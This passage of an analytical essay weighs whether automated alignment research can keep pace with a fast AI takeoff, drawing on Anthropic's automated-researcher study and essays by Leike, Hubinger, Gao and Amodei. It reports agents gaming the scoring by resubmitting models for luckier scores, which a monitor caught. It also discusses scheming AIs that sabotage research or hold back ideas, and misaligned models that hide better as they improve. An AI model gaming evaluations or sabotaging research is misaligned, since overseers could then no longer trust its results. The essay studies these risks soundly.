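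The plan works only if people can tell good alignment research from bad. This is easiest when they only need to check whether a number went up, and still fairly easy in ordinary science, where others can repeat an experiment or check a proof. Much alignment research is like that, but some is more like philosophy or futurism, where people can do little except think about the arguments and have often failed to agree. AI assistants can help people judge such work, but probably only up to a point. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that they would enable untrained online workers to evaluate new research in string theory. He suggests automating the experimental research first and using it to develop better ways of judging the rest.

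The AIs doing the research must also not be scheming, or people must get good research out of them even if they are. A scheming AI secretly works against the people it is supposed to help, and could sabotage its results or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks that scheming might not arise, or that developers might detect and prevent it, and finds it quite scary to rely on research from scheming AIs.

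Finally, the work needs enough time, computing power, staff and data. Alignment is a young field with few examples of good research to train on and few experts to give feedback. Carlsmith admits he has no clever solution to a shortage of resources, and he thinks restraint in developing more capable AI remains extremely important.

The difficulty of judging research also limits how much automation can make up for a short takeoff. Suppose people still have to do a share h of the work, and AI makes the rest k times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

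1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

With k = 100, research goes about 17 times faster if h is 5 percent, but only 3.3 times faster if h is 30 percent. A six-month takeoff would produce about eight years of research at today's pace in the first case and about 20 months in the second. Leike reports that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time deciding which research is worth doing, which suggests a low h. But if AI systems produce a hundred times as many results, people will have far more to judge, so today's fraction may be a poor guide to h.

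Hubinger supports automation too, but he doesn't think researchers can leave the hard problems to it. They may have to solve some of those problems before they can align an automated researcher. If they haven't worked on them themselves, they also won't know what to ask it to do or whether it is doing well. And the automated researcher may need more time than a race between companies allows.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers did

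*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested automated researchers on ten faults for which results are easy to score. These included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The study originally had a less careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

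For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent would read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the team's results, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A monitoring model checked the code before each run and rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger AI or used the test data.

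Chen and his co-authors measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, while one that closed 60 percent on all three would score 60 percent. This stops an agent from succeeding by improving on only the easiest tests.

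The agents reduced all ten faults, and Anthropic says they closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For every fault, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the authors selected still worked on other models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise.

Twenty-eight human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, also contributed 30 ideas. They had up to eight hours to develop a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

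Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average.

Anthropic's headline figures for deception make the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. The agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but this compares the agents' best methods with an average over six people. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human one, which implies that the best human method closed about 65 or 70 percent. The agents still did better, and they cost about $4 an hour in computing, while the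 human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. The paper suggests that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. At most, this applies to finding a training method, because people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them. Carlsmith expects those decisions to be the hard part.

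Another experiment is closer to what automated researchers would have to do during takeoff, when each model would help align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities, so the result is encouraging mainly if takeoff happens in small steps.

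A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. According to the paper, however, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the study doesn't show what would happen if they were scheming.

They also worry that alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when training takes half an hour, but some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and testing a remedy for those would take far longer. This lag would be a serious problem in a fast takeoff, even if every method worked.

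### Mistakes that nobody notices

Automated research could fail even if the AI systems are honest and capable. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such research may produce convincing work with critical errors that neither people nor AI systems spot. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next model was safe.

A commenter on Leike's essay explains why such errors might survive checking. Science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same ones. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20 percent chance of missing an error. The chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000, if they are independent, but 1 in 5 if they share the same blind spot.

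The agents in Anthropic's study tended to propose similar methods. Of those they proposed for sycophancy, 98 percent used the same basic technique. This did no obvious harm, because the tests would have exposed a bad technique. Where no test exists, a shared mistake could spread through the whole research programme.

Leike would avoid some of this by turning as much alignment research as possible into problems with measurable results. He also suggests having models repeat the most interesting findings many times, though copies of one model might repeat the same mistakes. He acknowledges that his team spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise AI on hard tasks without clear answers and made little progress. ARC's mathematical work is easier to automate because its results are easier to check.

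### Whether the results would survive a jump

The main objection to experiments on present models is that their results might stop applying after a jump in AI capabilities. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, writes in *takes on takeoff* that alignment methods that worked before the jump might become much less effective, and that their earlier success might give people a false sense of security. He adds that methods in which an AI supervises a slightly smarter one depend on there being no big jump between the two.

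The usual reply is that training is continuous. Developers shape an AI's goals and abilities together, a little at a time, rather than giving it goals once it is already powerful, and they can correct its behaviour throughout. Leike argues similarly that if each new model is only a small improvement on the last, developers can update their safeguards as they go.

But Gao points out that a continuous change in computing power or investment can still produce an abrupt change in what a system does. He describes three ways this might happen. Somebody could make an unexpected breakthrough. A different kind of thinking that never worked in small models could start to work in large ones. Or a model could do more of the same kind of thinking until its behaviour changed at some threshold. Experiments on present models are most likely to carry over in this last case, because much of the model would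 stay the same and an alignment method could rely on that. They are least reliable when a new kind of thinking takes over, since nobody knows which of today's failed ideas will work with a thousand times more computing power.

Hubinger gives an example of how steady training could change the kind of misalignment that developers face. A weak model that misbehaves tends to act like a villainous AI from fiction, because it can't convincingly imitate a superintelligence. As models improve, training may start to favour characters based on the model's own guess at how a real superintelligence would behave. A misaligned character of this kind could be much better at hiding. A defence that researchers had tested only on the fictional villain might then fail, even though training had progressed without a sudden jump.

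Anthropic's study offers only limited evidence against this. Its methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but a trillion-parameter model is 500 times larger than a 2-billion-parameter one. Size is also a crude measure of the changes Gao and Hubinger have in mind.

The continuity reply therefore works much better for some fast takeoffs than for others. If takeoff consists of many small improvements within a few months, experimental results could carry over from each model to the next. The main problem would be lack of time, which automated researchers might partly make up for. If takeoff is a single large jump, more researchers wouldn't help much, since they would all be studying the wrong kind of system. Someone who expects a jump needs a further reason to think that current models resemble future ones.

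### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Much of the evidence on acceleration comes from the AI companies. Leike says that people wrote most of his team's research code at the start of 2025, but Claude was writing almost all of it by the end of the year. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports that AI agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Google's Logan Kilpatrick has spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" at his company, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These examples show that AI now does a lot of research work, but not how much it speeds that research up.

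Estimates of the overall effect are more modest. Around November 2025, some of Anthropic's alignment managers said in an informal poll that they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to the number of staff, a manager who would give up a share x of their staff must think the tools multiply output by at least 1/(1 − x), which is 1.11 for 10 percent and 1.33 for 25 percent.

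Models have improved a lot since that poll, but in September 2026 Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. This is consistent with Amodei's claim that progress has become much faster. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast, a year's progress would take eight months, a big change but less than a doubling. The finding is evidence against the view that self-improvement has already started a fast takeoff. It is weaker evidence about next year, because a feedback loop may have only a small effect until AI can do nearly all of the work.

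### Slowing takeoff to make room for experiments

Amodei's answer to the shortage of time is to slow AI development. He wrote in September that the risk could fall greatly if slowing down gave researchers "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time on alignment. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, who on this view also have partial control over takeoff speed.

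Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days each time would then add 84 days. The proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to what Amodei says he needs.

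Even these totals are probably too high, because people and older models could carry on with the research during each wait. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a year or two would be too short in any case. He writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

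Slowing takeoff is still a coherent reason to experiment, because experimenters need a slower takeoff. But Anthropic also builds some of the models that are speeding up takeoff. Amodei argues that abstaining would leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that a careful company can make others compete on safety. That may justify building frontier AI, but researchers can do many experiments, including most of those in the August study, on small models that anyone can download.

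### Verdicts

Hubinger doesn't say in his essay that he expects a fast takeoff, so his work doesn't show a mismatch. Even if he does expect one, model organisms are a sensible choice because they let researchers study a fault before it appears on its own.

Leike's agenda depends on takeoff being continuous. If he expected a single large jump, he would have much less reason to audit each model and adjust the safeguards for the next. He expects small steps, so he fits the usual pattern better than his warnings about self-improvement suggest. The chance that those steps will come very quickly gives him a specific reason to automate alignment research, and he acted on it by co-authoring the April 2026 study. His view and agenda are consistent, although he has not yet found a good way to supervise research that is hard to score.

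Anthropic's case is less settled because Amodei predicts acceleration but doesn't say how long takeoff will last, so there may be no conflict. If he thinks takeoff will be fast unless somebody slows it, his wish to slow it reconciles that view with the company's experiments. The company's conduct so far only weakly supports this explanation, since it has accepted delays of weeks, while he says alignment could use a year or two. He has promised to extend the training delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January 2027. If the company goes ahead with training then without showing what it learned, his stated reason will look much weaker.
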